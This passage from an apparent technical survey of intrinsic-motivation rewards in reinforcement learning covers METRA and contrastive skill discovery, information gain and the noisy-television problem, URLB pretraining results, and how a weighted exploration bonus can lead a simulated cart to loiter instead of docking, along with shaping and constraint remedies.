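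Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA in five simulated environments: an ant, a half cheetah, a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen. In the last three, the agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, running each coverage experiment with eight random seeds. METRA had the highest coverage in most environments and was the only method that learned to make the quadruped and the humanoid move around. Temporal distance can depend on direction, as when dropping off a ledge takes one time step and climbing back takes fifty. In such cases, METRA uses the smaller number. The researchers did not test it on video games or in environments whose rules change over time.

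These comparisons favour methods that make agents travel. For the walking robots, the researchers measured coverage by counting the squares of floor, or the stretches of track, that an agent visited. For the quadruped and the humanoid, they also coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its location from the image. An agent that learned a thousand distinct poses but stayed in place would score almost nothing. The results show convincingly that METRA finds locomotion without being given coordinates, but they provide less evidence about whether it finds a wider range of useful behaviour.

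### The case for keeping mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, including Eysenbach, defend mutual information skill learning (MISL) in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024). They argue that METRA comes close to maximizing mutual information, with an extra term that favours exploration, so its success does not count against mutual information as an objective, even though it seemed to.

Their argument treats METRA's two networks separately. For the network φ, they write δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) for the displacement in one step, and use a known lower bound on the information between a transition and its label:

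I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[δ·z] − E[ln E′[exp(δ·z′)]]

Here E′ is an average over randomly drawn labels z′. The first term is large when displacements match their own labels, and the second subtracts how well they match random labels. Methods that compare true pairs with random ones are called *contrastive*. METRA trains φ on the same first term but limits the length of δ instead of using the second. For short displacements, the second term is approximately |δ|²/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. A penalty on squared length therefore has almost the same effect.

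METRA's limit is meant to hold at every step, but Zheng and colleagues noticed that the program enforces it only on average. After 20 million steps of training with the ant, the squared lengths averaged 0.9884 but varied widely from step to step. In two dimensions, the approximation predicts a slope of 0.25 between the squared length and the second term, and they measured 0.2309. When they replaced METRA's training objective for φ with the contrastive bound, the ant covered as much ground as before. This is strong evidence for the first half of their claim, at least on the ant.

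METRA rewards the policy with δ·z alone, where δ is the displacement and z is the skill label. The full bound also subtracts a second term, which Zheng and colleagues call an *anti-exploration term*. This term takes away more reward for larger displacements, regardless of how familiar the state is. With two-dimensional labels, displacements of 1 and 2 straight along the label earn 1 and 2 under METRA's reward. The full bound subtracts 0.24 from the first and 0.82 from the second, leaving 0.76 and 1.18, so moving twice as far adds only 0.41 instead of 1. For short displacements, the subtracted amount has the same quadratic form as the penalty that LSD removed from VIC's objective.

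Zheng and colleagues then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the contrastive bound and gives the policy METRA's reward. It also predicts the sum of future displacements under each label, known as successor features, from which it can calculate the value of an action directly. They compared the two methods on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, in which a robot arm handles objects, with ten random seeds each:

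| Environment | Coverage by CSF, compared with METRA | Share of time spent at a set goal, compared with METRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | About equal | Higher |
| Half cheetah | About equal | About equal |
| Humanoid | About equal | Slightly lower |
| Quadruped | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Kitchen | About equal | Slightly lower |
| Robobin | Much higher | About equal |

CSF matches METRA's coverage on four of the six tasks, exceeds it on one, and falls short on the other. Both methods are sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill label, which the researchers set separately for each environment. Neither worked reliably in a maze of rooms from the game-like environment MiniHack, where the layout changed each episode and the agent could see only part of it.

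When Zheng and colleagues put the anti-exploration term back into CSF's policy reward, so that the policy maximized the full bound, the ant failed to discover skills. Replacing the product δ·z with other ways of scoring a transition did as much damage, although those would also give valid bounds on mutual information. So mutual information explains how METRA learns its map of the states, and the Wasserstein distance is not needed. But these results add evidence for the earlier criticism of mutual information as a reward for behaviour. In all the methods that reliably made the ant walk far without being shown its coordinates, the policy's reward grows with the distance covered in some learned space, and this preference for distance does not follow from the definition of mutual information.

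### Adding human guidance

If the objective alone does not pick out useful skills, people can help select them before or after training. One way to do so before training is to restrict the discriminator's inputs, which works for more than locomotion. Park and colleagues trained a robot arm with several skill-discovery methods and based the skill reward only on the object the arm was supposed to handle. They gave the older methods an extra reward for mutual information between the robot's state and the object's state. Without this extra reward, LSD still moved the object in the widest range of directions, and in one environment it learned to pick the object up.

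Guidance after training leaves the reward untouched. Eysenbach and colleagues used DIAYN's discriminator to find the skill that best matches a reference motion, given as a sequence of states s₁, s₂, and so on. For each label they multiplied together the discriminator's probabilities,

q(z|s₁) × q(z|s₂) × q(z|s₃) × …

and ran the skill with the highest product. The half cheetah imitated demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. This approach can only retrieve what the agent has already learned, so the number of skills matters, and across 600 further demonstrations a set of 50 skills gave closer imitations than a set of 5. Those demonstrations came from other training runs of the same method, which made them easier to match than a person's would be.

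Eysenbach and colleagues also suggest that people could choose among skills an agent has already learned, which might take less of their time than judging its behaviour throughout training. Their choice would supply the task knowledge that the reward lacks. But if a simulated ant had learned only poses, people could not choose a skill that makes it walk.

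## Information gain: what an observation teaches the agent's model

Skill discovery gives little reward in unfamiliar states, but information gain tends to be highest there because the agent is least certain about the parameters of its model of the environment.

Let Θ be the unknown parameters and p(θ) the agent's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value after everything it has seen. In state s, the agent takes action a and observes the next state S′. The expected information gain is

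I(S′;Θ | s, a) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | S′, s, a) = E[D(p(θ | s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ))]

The middle expression is the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters. The last is the divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it, averaged over the next states it considers possible. Information gain is also known as *Bayesian surprise* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*).

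Because mutual information is symmetric, the same quantity equals

H(S′ | s, a) − H(S′ | s, a, Θ)

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses this form to separate two kinds of uncertainty. H(S′ | s, a) is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. H(S′ | s, a, Θ) is the *aleatoric* part, which would remain even if the agent knew the parameters. The difference is the *epistemic* part, which more data can reduce.

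### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent flips a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first flip, the agent expects heads with probability ½, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew θ, the remaining entropy would be 0.721 bits on average. The first flip therefore provides 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits of information about θ. The change in the agent's belief gives the same answer. A head changes the belief from a flat density to the density 2θ, and a tail changes it to 2(1 − θ). In both cases, the KL divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.279 bits.

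After one head, the agent expects another with probability 2/3. The entropy of the second flip is 0.918 bits, of which 0.721 would remain if the agent knew the bias, so the flip yields 0.197 bits of information about the bias.

A curiosity reward based on *prediction error* pays the agent for predicting badly. One version is the surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to the outcome. Its expected value is the total uncertainty, without the subtraction:

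| Coin | Expected surprisal of the next flip | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias, no flips yet | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| Unknown bias, after one flip | 0.918 bits | 0.197 bits |
| Unknown bias, after 5 heads in 10 flips | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| Unknown bias, after 50 heads in 100 flips | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Surprisal does not distinguish a new coin from one that the agent knows to be fair. The next flip of either coin gives a reward of 1 bit, and the fair coin will give 1 bit on every later flip, although the agent can learn nothing from it.

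An observation can be informative and still leave the agent less certain. If the unknown coin lands heads twice and then tails, the tail makes the agent less sure of the bias. The divergence between its beliefs before and after the tail is still positive, at 0.437 bits, because those beliefs have changed. The divergence equals the fall in uncertainty only on average.

Describing the bias as odds instead of a probability would not change the reward, but a different starting belief would. If the agent starts with the belief it would otherwise reach after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips, its first flip earns only 0.007 bits. The designer's choice of model and prior therefore determines what the agent can learn and how much reward it gets for each observation, even though no goal appears in the formula.

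### The noisy television

Prediction error can work well as a reward when most surprises are learnable. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it to train agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks produces less familiar patterns, while losing all lives returns the agent to a familiar screen. The researchers suggest that game designers design games to reward players who seek novelty.

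Rewarding prediction error works poorly when the environment contains randomness that the agent cannot learn to predict. Even a perfect model then makes prediction errors, so the agent earns the most reward by seeking out the most random transitions. In the standard thought experiment, a television shows unpredictable pictures and the agent watches it indefinitely.

Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in the games, so they used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to test for it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal with this reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when the researchers added a prediction-error bonus. They then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random.

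The television drastically slowed learning with both encodings tested, one from a fixed random network and one from *inverse dynamics*, which learns features by inferring the action from the observations before and after it. Inverse-dynamics features are meant to leave out what the agent cannot affect, but the agent could affect the television with a remote control. In longer runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the television does not always prevent learning, at least for agents that also receive a reward for reaching the goal.

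An agent rewarded for ideal information gain would watch the television for a while and then leave. Suppose the television has 32 channels, each press picks one at random, and the agent knows the channels but considers every set of odds equally plausible. The first press yields 0.59 bits about the odds. If the odds are in fact even, the next press after the first thousand yields about 0.02 bits, though its surprisal is still about 5 bits. By then, the agent would gain more information from almost any unexplored room.

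### VIME: measuring the change in a network's beliefs

For a coin, the agent can update its beliefs exactly. For a neural network with thousands of weights, exact updating is usually impossible. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it with a *Bayesian neural network*, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. The network predicts the next state, and the spread of its weights represents the agent's uncertainty. The reward comes from the following steps:

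1. The agent acts and observes the next state.
2. The program calculates how the weights' means and standard deviations would shift if the network learned from this one transition.
3. The divergence between the shifted and the original distributions, divided by the typical size of recent divergences, becomes a bonus on top of the task reward.
4. At regular intervals, the program trains the network properly on transitions drawn at random from a memory of recent experience.

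If one weight's mean shifts by δ and its standard deviation σ stays the same, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²) nats. A shift of 0.1 gives 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1, but only 0.005 when σ is 1. The agent therefore gets a much larger reward for an observation that shifts a confident belief than for one that shifts an uncertain belief by the same amount.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks with a single sparse reward: driving a car out of a valley, swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a simulated cheetah forward by more than five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded. Agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly, even though none of the tasks contained a source of unpredictable observations like a noisy television. VIME reached the goal in most cases, which is good evidence that changes in belief can guide exploration better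 than prediction error. The results don't show that VIME resists noise, because the tasks didn't test for it.

VIME treats its network's weights as independent of one another, which they rarely are. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested when VIME's network was replaced with one that modelled uncertainty better. The policy's learning algorithm was the same, so the improvement probably came from the better estimate of information gain.

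### Disagreement within an ensemble

An approximation that needs less computation trains several networks on the agent's experience and treats each as one plausible set of parameters. The estimate of information gain is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, measures how much the networks' predictions vary.

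Two networks predict whether a lamp will come on. If one assigns a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the reward is the difference, 0.531 bits. If both networks assign 0.5, the reward is zero. Both model the lamp as random, so watching it will not show which network is right.

An ensemble can also score an action before the agent takes it, whereas VIME can score it only after the agent reaches the next state. Caron and colleagues used this to plan, with an agent that simulated 10 possible futures of 100 steps each with its ensemble and learned from the information gain in them. The agent again had to drive a car out of a valley, with movement noise that was greater at high speed and near the valley floor. Within 1,000 steps, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs. When the reward was the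 entropy of the prediction, with nothing subtracted for irreducible noise, it succeeded in only 8.

The gap of 17 successes to 10 remained when the noise was the same everywhere. In theory, constant noise adds the same amount to the entropy in every state and should not change which states look best, so part of the advantage must come from something else, such as approximation errors in the ensemble. Planning also mattered, since an agent that received the information-gain bonus but did not plan failed in every run with constant noise.

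### How a poor approximation brings the noise back

Some ensemble methods simplify further and reward the variance of the networks' predictions. This variance is not information gain, because it is not compared with the noise in the observations. For example, suppose two dials each show a fixed value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on the steady dial and 10 on the noisy one. If each network trains on its own 100 readings of each dial and predicts the average, the variance between the networks' predictions will be about 0.01 for the steady dial and 1 for the noisy dial, so the reward for the noisy dial will be 100 times as large.

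If an agent knew the noise levels but started with no idea of either value, it would learn the same amount from its next reading of either dial, ½ log₂(1 + 1/100), or 0.007 bits. The variance reward shrinks as readings accumulate, but before it does, it leads the agent to choose the noisier dial.

VIME could have a similar problem. With exact updating, the agent's beliefs would settle as it watched the television, but if its network kept adjusting its weights to each random picture, the agent would keep earning reward. Burda and colleagues point out that even predictable events can look random if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple for its environment, or the observations hide part of the state. Information gain solves the television problem in theory, but a working agent can only estimate it, and the agent's resistance to noise depends on that estimate.

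### Learning progress and other recent methods

An older idea avoids estimating beliefs. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward, from 1991, was the prediction error, and the first proposed remedy for the television problem, from the same year, was to reward errors that fall over time.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) revives this idea as Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. If the squared error in a new room falls from 4 to 2, the reward is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If the error on a television stays the same, the reward is 0, however large the error is.

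Under simplifying assumptions, including noise of constant size, the researchers prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero and is never less than a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on information gain for a given reward, so an observation with a high reward may still teach the model little.

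They tested LPM on the car in the valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The averages over five runs include these:

| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
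| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Coverage collapsed when the reward was prediction error, as expected when the agent can switch the noise on itself. It fell by a third with ensemble disagreement, which fits the example of the dials, and fell least with LPM. However, LPM's lead over the ensemble under noise is smaller than the variation between its own runs, and without noise it explored less than the ensemble. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM had the best coverage in both noisy versions (1,434 and 1,340 places), while another method was best without noise. These results support using learning progress where noise is likely, but not everywhere.

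*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) isolates the problem more cleanly with a 30-by-30 grid. Half the cells have learnable 200-pixel patterns, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps with one of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards, the agent's model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half. The error that no training could remove on the random half was about the same, 7.07, so the agent had learned almost nothing. With another of his 1991 rewards, the error on the learnable half was 2.94.

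Some methods remove noise by specifying in advance what to ignore. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses an environment with butterflies that move at random. Their movement has no parameters to learn, so observing it provides no information gain. The exploration bonus therefore leaves the butterflies' positions out of the count of how often the agent has met a situation. This is sound if the movement is random, but the designer has to identify the noise for the agent. The paper acknowledges that its simple environments do not test whether an agent actively avoids noise.

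### A reward that fades

Caron and colleagues prove that information gain tends to zero as observations accumulate, provided the environment is fixed and the agent's model can represent it. The agent eventually has nothing left to learn, so any task reward alone then determines which states it values. Caron and colleagues give no such guarantee for prediction error, which can stay high wherever there is noise.

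The fading may take a long time. For smooth environments and a suitable model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions in the model's input, and α a measure of smoothness. If α is 1, halving this quantity takes 16 times as many observations with two dimensions and 1,024 times as many with eight. The rate assumes that the agent gathers data passively, and one that chooses informative actions may do better.

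The way the bonus is implemented can also delay its fading. VIME divides each divergence by the typical size of recent ones, so the bonus does not shrink just because all the divergences do. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the bonus's influence still fades, since the differences between divergences disappear once the model has learned everything. But when the divisor is also shrinking, small differences may continue to influence the agent for some time.

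Rewards for control do not fade as the agent learns. The cart in the open yard has 2 bits of empowerment on its thousandth visit, just as on its first, and ten perfectly recognizable skills keep earning 2.30 nats per step after training has finished. If a television reliably responded to its remote control, it would soon provide no more information gain, but it would still provide empowerment, even if its programmes were worthless.

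During training, the contrast is less sharp, because an agent that is still learning what its actions do has only a changing estimate of its control. Massari and colleagues compared rewards inspired by the two ideas in small grid worlds, with ten runs per agent. In a three-room maze, the curiosity-based agent took 0.33 million steps on average to master the task, the empowerment-based agent took 0.67 million, and an agent with neither bonus took 6.7 million. In a corridor with a key and a locked door, the empowerment-based agent was the fastest. The researchers take this as some support for the conjecture that empowerment can drive exploration, contrary to the usual view. However, their curiosity reward was the error in compressing an observation, and their empowerment reward was the difference between the losses of two networks that were still learning. The experiment therefore did not compare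 information gain and empowerment as defined.

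## Using the signal before or alongside a task reward

Most designers who give an agent a mutual-information reward eventually want it to perform a task. They can use *pretraining*, in which the agent trains on the mutual-information reward alone and later learns a task starting from what it has acquired, or they can train it on the sum of the mutual-information and task rewards. Pretraining is worthwhile if it makes later tasks quicker to learn. Adding the rewards can also speed up learning, but the agent may learn to pursue the mutual-information reward at the expense of the task.

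### A guarantee for an unknown task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first optimality result for skill discovery. They represent each policy by its state occupancy. Before anyone knows the task, the agent adopts a starting occupancy ρ. An opponent then chooses the reward r, and the agent adapts by moving to a new occupancy ρ*. Its total cost is

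[best possible return under r − return of ρ* under r] + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The bracket is the *regret*, the return that the agent still misses after adapting. The divergence penalizes moving away from the starting occupancy. The agent chooses ρ* to minimize their sum. According to the theorem, the starting occupancy that gives the smallest sum under the worst possible reward is the average occupancy of the skills that maximize mutual information, and that sum equals the maximum mutual information.

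The agent can always remove its regret by moving all the way to the best occupancy for r, so its total penalty never has to exceed the divergence between that occupancy and its starting point. The opponent can multiply the reward by a very large number, so that any remaining regret outweighs the divergence and the agent has to move all the way. The worst case is therefore the divergence to the furthest occupancy that is best for some reward. A classic result in information theory shows that the starting point that minimizes this greatest divergence is the average occupancy of the most informative set of skills.

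Suppose an agent can move immediately to any of three states, A, B and C, and stay there. The most informative skills are staying in A, staying in B and staying in C, each used a third of the time. Their mutual information with the state is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and on average the agent spends equal time in each state. Whichever state the task rewards, adapting takes at most 1.58 bits. If the agent had instead started with 80 per cent of its time in A and 10 per cent in each of the others, adapting to a task that rewarded B could take log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

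The guarantee applies to the worst task, not the average one. If nine tasks in ten rewarded A and the rest were split between B and C, moving all the way from the uneven start would take 0.62 bits on average, compared with 1.58 from the uniform start. A designer who knows roughly which tasks are coming can therefore do better on average than the theorem's solution.

The adaptation step is also idealized. It is one exact step of natural gradient descent, a method that measures the size of each change by its effect on a distribution, here the state occupancy. A real agent can only change the weights of its policy network, and must find out by trial which states the new policy visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine acknowledge that computing their step would require exploring the environment. The theorem describes precisely what mutual information prepares an agent for, but it does not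 predict how many steps of practice a robot would save.

### How many skills mutual information can find

The same analysis shows that each skill must be the best policy for some reward that depends only on the state. Any mixture of achievable occupancies is also achievable, so the achievable occupancies form a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward that depends only on the state has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some such reward. Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from their average, so maximizing it pushes the skills to the corners.

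Most corners may still have no corresponding skill. With |S| states and |A| actions, there can be up to |A|^|S| corners, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that maximizing mutual information finds at most |S| distinct skills, provided that not too many corners have the same divergence from a single point. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions would then have at most 10 skills but up to 1,048,576 optimal policies.

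The proof is by counting equations and unknowns. All the skills in use must have the same divergence from their average, since otherwise the agent could increase the mutual information by using the more distant ones more often. The average has |S| − 1 free values, because its probabilities sum to 1, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns, and another skill would satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Extra labels therefore produce duplicates of existing skills, and a continuous label does not add distinct skills either.

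There can also be fewer skills than states. Suppose an agent has three actions, and each sends it to A, B or C with the same probabilities wherever it is:

| Action repeated | Share of time in A | Share in B | Share in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Using the first two actions equally often gives 0.45 bits of mutual information. The third diverges from their average by only 0.22 bits, so including it would lower the mutual information, and the optimal set leaves it out. But the third action is the best policy for any task that rewards only C.

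Trying out the learned skills and keeping the best one can therefore give poor results on many tasks, however long the agent has practised. The theorem supports starting from the whole set, by following a skill drawn at random. In the DIAYN experiments, by contrast, the researchers fine-tuned the skill that already scored best on the task.

### Pretraining on a benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pretraining works with real learning algorithms. The benchmark has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each has four tasks, such as running, jumping or reaching a particular corner. An agent first practises for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then trains on one task for 100,000 steps. Its score is a percentage of what a standard algorithm achieves after 2 million steps of training on that task. The eight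 methods tested used the same underlying learning algorithm and ten random seeds each, so they differed only in their intrinsic reward.

No method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40 to 70 per cent of the reference score. The three skill-based methods, which included DIAYN and APS, did worse as a group than both the methods that reward prediction error or uncertainty and those that reward a wide spread of states. None of the three had the best average score on any task. The strongest results came from intrinsic rewards other than mutual information. Two methods that reward spread did best with direct state readings, and one that rewards prediction error did best with camera images.

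Agents that read the state directly often gained little from pretraining, since a network without it was competitive with most of the methods when given the same 100,000 task steps. With images, a network without pretraining did much worse, which suggests that a large part of the benefit came from learning to interpret the images. Longer pretraining did not reliably help, and in 9 of 18 comparisons the final score stayed flat or fell as it continued. Laskin and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods. They suggest that better fine-tuning could help, particularly for skill-based methods, whose policies take a skill label as input.

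A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores on the image version, using an agent that also learned a model of its environment. The low scores of 2021 therefore did not reflect a general limit on pretraining. However, the paper points out that the benchmark is easier for model-based agents because its practice and task environments are almost identical. An agent can reuse its model of how a leg moves even if none of the behaviour it practised is useful. Pretraining still helped when the researchers tested their agents under visual changes and physical disturbances.

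### What the learned features contain

More recent work has examined what skill discovery teaches an agent about its surroundings. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed contrastive successor features (CSF), the method that Zheng and colleagues built to match METRA. CSF trains a network φ that turns each observation o, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called *features*. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

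φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s)

where s and s′ are the true states behind two consecutive observations and A is a fixed matrix. Features with this property are *identifiable* up to a linear map, meaning that they match the true state except for a fixed mixing and rescaling of its coordinates.

If the true state is a robot's position on a floor, the features might measure distance along rotated or stretched axes, but they would still record the position. If A is invertible, a reward for moving east is then a weighted sum of the changes in two features. After pretraining, an agent given this task has to learn only two weights to predict its reward, without relearning how to read the images, though it must still learn how to move.

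The assumptions are demanding. Each step must change the state by the same amount, so a robot that speeds up or stands still violates this assumption. The changes under each skill must cluster around that skill's direction in a particular bell-shaped distribution, and over all skills they must point in every direction equally often. Different states must also produce different observations. Reizinger and colleagues defend the two assumptions about directions by citing measurements of CSF, but those measurements describe changes in the learned features rather than in the true state. Their simulator experiments provide more direct support because they compared the features with the true state, and found that CSF recovered the true state from both direct readings and images.

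They also prove that a policy that acts as randomly as possible does not produce diverse skills, because its movements no longer depend on the label. This is an argument against DIAYN's reward for random actions, at least when the aim is to learn good features.

### Costs outside the comparison

Benchmarks usually count only the steps taken with a task reward and leave out earlier practice. In Laskin and colleagues' benchmark, an agent practises for 2 million steps and then trains on the task for 100,000. This total of 2.1 million steps achieves at most 70 per cent of what 2 million steps on the task alone would. If the same practice is used for all four tasks for a given body, the total is 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training on each task separately.

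Practice wears out a physical robot, whereas in a simulator it uses only computing time. Laskin and colleagues also warn that capable robots which practise without a task could damage themselves or their surroundings. A task reward lets the designer end training once the robot can do the task, but it does not prevent such damage either.

Task knowledge can also enter through the choice of settings. Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept those that performed best. If a designer scores candidate settings on the tasks, the tasks have already influenced the practice. Choosing which parts of the state count in the reward can also bring in task knowledge, and the robot-arm experiments below depend heavily on that choice.

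### When the bonus is worth more than the goal

In joint training, the agent receives

r = r_task + β r_int

where β is the weight of the intrinsic reward. Suppose the cart is next to a dock that pays 1 and ends the episode. If the cart waits outside instead, it earns an intrinsic reward of 0.1 per step, or 0.1β after weighting. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth

0.1β / (1 − 0.99) = 10β

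The agent therefore does better by waiting whenever β is greater than 0.1. At β = 0.2, waiting is worth 2, twice as much as docking. A learning algorithm that trains the cart never to dock is working correctly, because that policy maximizes the reward as written.

A safe weight in one setting may be far too high in another. If the discount factor rises to 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.01. If the cart waits in the open yard, where its empowerment is 2 bits, the threshold at the original discount factor is 0.005. If the cart needs 100 steps to reach the dock and earns no bonus on the way, the reward for docking is discounted to 0.37 at the start, so waiting gives the higher return at any β above 0.037.

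A time limit changes the behaviour but not the threshold. If every episode lasts at most 100 steps and β is a little above 0.1, the cart earns the most reward by waiting 99 steps and docking on the last one. A designer who checks only whether the cart docks before the deadline would see it succeed in every episode.

### Fading, potentials and constraints

One remedy is to reduce β during training. If β starts at 0.5 and halves every 100,000 steps, it falls below the threshold of 0.1 after 300,000 steps, and docking becomes the best policy again. But by then the agent has spent 300,000 steps learning to wait. If it has stopped entering the dock, it no longer receives the task reward and has to discover it again. Empowerment and skill rewards need such a schedule, but ideal information gain fades without one as the agent learns.

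Another remedy is to turn the bonus into potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential Φ is β times the empowerment of the state, and each move adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Waiting in the same state earns −0.01Φ per step, for a discounted total of −Φ. Docking earns 1 − Φ, because the end state has a potential of 0. Docking is therefore better by 1, whatever the value of β.

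Empowerment suits potential-based shaping because it is a fixed function of the state in a known environment. An estimate that changes during training also works, as long as, when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the same number it added on arrival. However, the bonus can only guide early learning. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent better initial value estimates, so it cannot keep the agent exploring once experience has corrected those estimates.

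A designer can also put the task first by maximizing the intrinsic reward subject to a minimum task return. If the cart must achieve at least 95 per cent of the best task return, it can wait for five steps before docking, since 0.99⁵ is 0.951, but not for six. This limit holds however large the bonus is. But such constraints usually apply to the average over episodes, so the cart could also satisfy this one by docking immediately in 19 episodes out of 20 and waiting forever in the other. A designer who needs the job done every time needs a stricter constraint. The designer also has to know what return is achievable. Before the agent has earned any task reward, every policy it has tried falls short of a demanding minimum, so the constraint gives it nothing to learn from.

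Of these three, potential-based shaping gives the strongest guarantee, and a constraint allows the most continued exploration for a known loss in task performance. Fading is the simplest, but it works only if the agent still reaches the goal after the bonus is gone. Pretraining avoids the conflict in the final objective because the agent learns the task without the bonus, although the agent can have the same trouble unlearning habits.

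### Rewarding control and task progress together

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, developed the theory of the weighted sum for empowerment. In their first method, the agent maximizes the discounted sum of

α r_task + β ln [p(a|s, s′) / π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy takes action a in state s, and p(a|s, s′) is the probability that the agent took a, given that it ended up in s′. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state, so the bonus is the effective empowerment of the policy that is also doing the task. The mathematics is harder than for an ordinary reward because p changes whenever the policy does. Provably, there is still a single set of best values for the states, and a repeated calculation, with the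 Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as an inner loop, converges to it.

Because the bonus depends on the policy, it can keep the agent from always taking the best action. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each leads to a different outcome, and the episode then ends. An agent that always took the rewarded action would have no effective empowerment. With α and β both equal to 1, the best policy takes the rewarded action only 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, that rises to more than 99.99 per cent.

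Their second method learns empowerment separately and adds it to the task reward as a fixed bonus for each state. The agent can then commit to one action, but the loitering problem applies in full. In a small grid world, the two goals conflicted because the task was to reach the lower left, while the states with the most empowerment were in the upper right.

Leibfried and colleagues tested two methods on simulated robots, with ten seeds per method, and found faster early learning on three pendulum tasks. The first method also improved early learning for the ant, and the second helped soft actor-critic, a strong standard algorithm, with the hopper and the humanoid. Neither method beat soft actor-critic consistently. The researchers attribute the mixed results to tasks in which valuable states have low empowerment or less valuable states have high empowerment, and they suggest changing the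 balance between empowerment and task reward during training. Their results support using empowerment as early guidance, but not as a permanent part of the objective.

*MaxInfoRL* (2024) instead combines the task reward with information gain and a reward for random actions. The paper reports better results than its baselines on many benchmarks, including difficult image-based control tasks. The method needs an ensemble of networks to estimate information gain, which adds computation, and a second policy to enforce one of its constraints. Its theoretical guarantees cover only bandit problems, where the agent's actions do not affect later states. In such problems the agent cannot give up a future goal by waiting, so the guarantees do not address loitering.

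Some of the largest reported gains come from tasks where the task reward alone gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) added estimated empowerment, weighted by 0.1, to the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent consistently left the first room and collected rewards, while an agent trained on the score alone earned none.

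### Two experiments with robot arms

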